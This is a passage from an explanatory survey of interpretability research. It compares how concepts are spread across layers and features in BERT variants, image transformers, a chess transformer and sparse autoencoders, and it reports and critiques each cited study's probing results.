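de Vries, van Cranenburgh and Nissim (2020), in *What's so special about BERT's layers?*, found that this kind of averaging hides differences even within part-of-speech tagging. They tested BERTje, a Dutch version of BERT, and the multilingual mBERT, both with 12 layers, on four tasks in Dutch. The order of the tasks was broadly the same as in English. For most tasks, the mixing weights peaked somewhere in layers 5 to 9 and then declined, with earlier peaks in mBERT than in BERTje.

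They then trained a separate part-of-speech probe on each layer of both models, including the input vectors, which made 26 probes. All 26 were right about 85% of the words in the test. The other 1,720 words showed different patterns for different tags:

- Closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, improved over roughly the first six layers and then mostly stayed level.
- Nouns and proper nouns reached high scores early and changed little afterwards, although they declined somewhat in BERTje.
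- Verbs kept improving for longer.
- Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the later layers.

A single peak for "part of speech" therefore combines several different profiles. Errors also changed with depth. Probes on early layers more often mistook verbs for determiners, while those on later layers more often mistook nouns for adjectives. BERTje's probes tagged the adjective "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") correctly in the first few layers, wrongly in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and correctly again after that. De Vries and colleagues conclude that anyone using BERT's activations should combine several layers instead of picking the one with the best overall score.

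The way words were selected makes the layers look more different than they are. A word entered the analysis if any of the 26 probes got it wrong, so random errors by individual probes would also make words seem to appear and disappear between layers. Retraining the probes with other random seeds would show how many of these changes are real. But the decline for adjectives and adverbs appeared in both models, so it is less likely to be chance.

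These results are compatible with the concentration that Tenney and colleagues found. In the Dutch models, every probe classified the same 85% of words correctly, so raw accuracy varied little across layers, staying between 85% and 100%. The mixing weights and gains depend much more on the remaining words. Parts of speech can therefore have similar accuracy across layers but concentrated gains, like many of AlphaZero's concepts.

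### The layers that transfer best

Transfer scores test whether some depths are generally more informative than others, though they don't measure a particular concept. In 2025, Skean and colleagues used 32 tasks covering text classification, grouping similar texts and ranking texts by relevance. Averaged over tasks, the best intermediate layer beat the last layer by 2 to 16 percentage points, depending on the model, and was often about halfway through the network.

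The best intermediate layer's 16-point lead over the last layer is too large to be due to chance, even though one of many intermediate layers would often beat the last layer by chance. The lead doesn't show that useful information is concentrated, because it could also occur if the middle ten layers all did equally well and the last layer did worse. In either case, someone looking for a good layer could do better than the last one.

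Image transformers behaved differently. The researchers probed five of them at every layer, using ImageNet classes. Accuracy rose all the way to the last layers in four of them: ViT, which trained on labelled images, and BEiT, DINOv2 and MAE, which learned without labels. In the fifth, AIM, accuracy peaked at an intermediate layer. AIM learned by predicting the next patch of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token.

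Skean and colleagues conclude that this type of training, called autoregressive, produces the peak in the middle. The results for AIM support this, because it is trained the way most language models are, but on images like the other image models. But BERT isn't autoregressive, and its intermediate layers also beat its last one on the text tasks. A broader explanation may be that a last layer trained to predict a specific word or patch drops information that other tasks need, whereas ViT is tested on the same kind of output it was trained to produce.

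### Expansion and compression of the activations

Geometric scores are computed from activations without using concepts or labels. One of them, the effective rank, measures roughly how many directions a set of activations varies along. It has the same formula as the effective number of layers, e^H, but H is the entropy of the shares of variance along each direction. Four directions with shares of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 give an effective rank of 1.8, because most of the variance lies along one direction.

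Skean and colleagues applied this kind of entropy to the tokens within a text. In Pythia-410M it dropped sharply in the middle layers, meaning the tokens' activations lay along fewer directions. The drop grew during training, while the earliest layers changed little after the first phase. They suggest that the middle layers filter out detail and keep what matters, which would explain why they transfer well. However, the best layer was also an intermediate one in BERT, where entropy stayed high throughout, and in Mamba, a language model with a different design, where it stayed fairly level. A model's best layer can evidently be in the middle without this kind of compression.

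Li, Agrawal and colleagues, in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025), followed effective rank over training time instead of depth. At each checkpoint, they took the last layer's activations for the final token of 15,000 texts. They studied OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters and Pythia models with up to 12 billion, and found the same three phases in both families:

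1. While the learning rate was still increasing from its low starting value, the activations collapsed onto a few directions.
2. The effective rank then grew by a factor of two to three.
3. Later it fell again, as the variance became concentrated along the strongest directions.

The loss fell almost steadily throughout and did not reflect these changes. The Pythia models' predictions matched the statistics of short word sequences most closely near the end of the expansion. Accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, improved during both expansion and compression. Accuracy on TriviaQA, which asks for facts without offering choices, rose mostly during compression. Li and colleagues suggest that the model learns short-range patterns first and connections across longer texts later. The timing fits that explanation, but it doesn't show that compression caused the improvement,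 since many other things change over the same period.

The larger OLMo-2 model also appeared to go through further expansion and compression late in training, so the phases do not follow a fixed sequence with an end point. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training after pretraining expanded the representation again, while reinforcement learning with checkable rewards compressed it.

This compression happens within a layer, so it is weak evidence about whether a concept occupies fewer layers. Li and colleagues saw the same three phases at intermediate layers, so the whole network could compress while every concept's profile across layers kept the same shape. The strongest direction might also not correspond to any concept that people have named.

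### The regions that concepts occupy

Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, combined geometry with named concepts. They asked which region of a layer's activation space a concept's examples occupy, and whether other examples fall into the same region. Their method describes the region with a simple shape, a capsule:

1. Average the directions of the concept's examples to get an axis.
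2. Find the example whose direction is furthest from the axis, measured by 1 minus the cosine similarity. This distance is the capsule's span.
3. Record the shortest and longest activation vectors among the examples.
4. Count a new example as inside if its direction and length are both within these limits.

Coverage is the share of the concept's new examples that fall inside. If ρ₊ is this share and ρ₋ is the share of other examples that also fall inside, the disentanglement score is

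ρ₊/(ρ₊ + ρ₋).

It is 1 if only the concept's examples fall inside the capsule and 0.5 if examples with and without the concept fall inside equally often. The researchers fitted each capsule to 50 examples and tested it on 50 others. The values are averages over all layers and concepts, and the last column is a rough estimate of ρ₋ from the other two columns.

| Network | Concepts | Coverage | Disentanglement | Other examples inside |
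|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, images | Objects and regions | 0.941 | 0.551 | 77% |
| Qwen2-VL-2B, image encoder | Objects and regions | 0.946 | 0.504 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, text | Particular words | 0.950 | 0.786 | 26% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, text | Mathematical terms | 0.932 | 0.607 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, text | Annotated meanings | 0.937 | 0.566 | 72% |

The capsules for visual concepts exclude almost nothing. In several image encoders, disentanglement rose markedly in the last layers, but from a starting value near 0.5. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, it mostly fell with depth, especially for particular words.

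This contrast may come from the choice of concepts as much as from the difference between images and text. A word is part of the model's input, so early layers can identify it easily, while later layers have to predict the next word. An image model has to infer an object in a photograph from many patches. A fairer comparison would use concepts that are equally hard to identify from the input in both kinds of model.

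A layer can also score low without having lost the concept. The furthest example sets the span, so one unusual image can widen the capsule a great deal. The shape may also be a poor fit. At layer 12 of CLIP ViT-B/32, images of stripes formed two clusters in different directions, and a capsule wide enough for both also covers the space between them. A linear probe could still separate stripes from everything else. Tang and colleagues chose the shape for its simplicity and don't claim that concepts have it.

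They also trained a CLIP model from scratch and compared six checkpoints at five depths, starting from epoch 10. Capsules became wider in blocks 2 to 8, but in the final block the typical span shrank from about 0.61 to 0.28, so the examples of each concept drew closer together near the output. This fits the rise in disentanglement in the late layers of finished encoders, but a smaller span doesn't by itself show better separation. If the examples of all concepts had moved towards one shared direction, the capsules would all have shrunk but could have overlapped as much as before.

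Reinforcement learning changed much less. In Qwen2-VL, trained to answer questions about images, the axes moved almost entirely in the final layer, where the cosine distance reached about 0.026. For comparison, two axes fitted to separate sets of 50 examples in an unchanged model differ by 0.014 on average. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on mathematical problems raised its accuracy from 51.2% to 53.6% and left most concepts almost unchanged. One exception was the minute as a unit of time, whose span at layer 27 fell from 0.711 to 0.594. So few concepts changed that it is unclear whether these changes contributed to the higher accuracy.

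### Chess concepts in a transformer

AlphaZero's concept scores mostly levelled off after the first half of the network, but those of a chess-playing transformer declined. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied an 18-layer, 270-million-parameter model that plays at grandmaster level without searching through future moves. They took six concepts from a standard collection of 1,500 positions, such as control of the centre and knight outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to drive away.

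The researchers trained three kinds of probe at layers 2, 5, 10 and 15. Two were linear and read only the token from which the model estimates how good its chosen move is. The third was a small neural network that read all 79 input tokens. At layers 2 and 5, the accuracy of the logistic probe, one of the two linear probes, was mostly between 70% and 85%. By layer 15 it had dropped to between 50% (chance) and 65%.

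A decline like this still gives a fairly even profile. If the four layers had accuracies of 80%, 80%, 70% and 58%, the rescaled scores would be 0.60, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.16, and the evenness would be 0.93.

Lomasov and colleagues interpret the decline as a shift from human concepts to representations that are foreign to people but better for winning. The decline may have a simpler explanation. The input includes the move under consideration, and two of the six concepts are advances of particular pawns, so a probe at layer 2 might succeed just by recognising a pawn move. The later layers turn the position and the move into a prediction, and they may no longer keep the move itself easy to read. Probing the raw input would show how much of the early accuracy comes from the move being in the input.

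The information may also have remained in other tokens. The accuracy of the probe that used every token declined too, but this is weak evidence against that possibility because the probe was inaccurate from the start, scoring 57% to 67% on ordinary chess, compared with 77% to 86% for the better linear probe. It also had to apply a single weight per token to all 1,024 activations, so it could not pick out different information from different squares.

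Another test used 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in a random arrangement. Probes trained on ordinary chess scored 1 to 12 percentage points lower on these positions, depending on the concept and the probe. They had therefore relied partly on features that correlate with the concepts in ordinary positions. The study examined only the finished model, so it doesn't show whether these concepts faded from the later layers as the model became stronger.

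### Few features or few layers

A concept's spread over the features within a layer is separate from its spread over layers. Suppose network A has one feature for "employer" in each of its 12 layers, while network B represents the concept only in layer 6, where it is spread over 1,000 features. The concept is far more concentrated within a layer in A, but its evenness across layers is 1 in A and 0 in B.

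*AlignSAE* (2025) concentrates concepts within a layer by design. The method starts with an ordinary sparse autoencoder for one layer of GPT-2 and continues training it on labelled questions about invented people's birthplaces, employers and other facts. Each of the six types of fact gets its own feature, called a slot. The training rewards the autoencoder for activating the right slot and for predicting the answer from the slots alone. It also penalises correlation between the slots and the other 10,000 features.

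| Test | Layer 0 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Right slot most active | 23.8% | 100% |
| Right slot most active, new question wording | 16.5% | 91.2% |
| Answer changes as intended when another slot is amplified | 4.0% | 84.7% |

Guessing among six slots would be right 16.7% of the time, so the slots at layer 0 hardly worked. The middle layers were the best place to build usable slots, but the autoencoder's reconstruction error at layer 6 was over 1,000 times that at layer 0.

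The concentration on about one feature per concept results from the labels. The paper says that the one-to-one mapping comes from its training objective and may not reflect how GPT-2 organises the information. The comparison with the hundreds or thousands of features in an ordinary autoencoder also needs care, because the paper's formula for the effective number of features covers only the slots. With six slots, the result can never exceed six, however much of the concept remains in the other 10,000 features.

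Without the penalty on correlation, the right slot was still the most active for 69% of newly worded questions, but amplifying another slot changed the answer as intended in only 4.6% of cases. The other features probably still carried enough of the original concept to keep the answer the same. A concept that seems to sit in one feature when researchers read the slots can therefore turn out to be spread over many when they try to change it.
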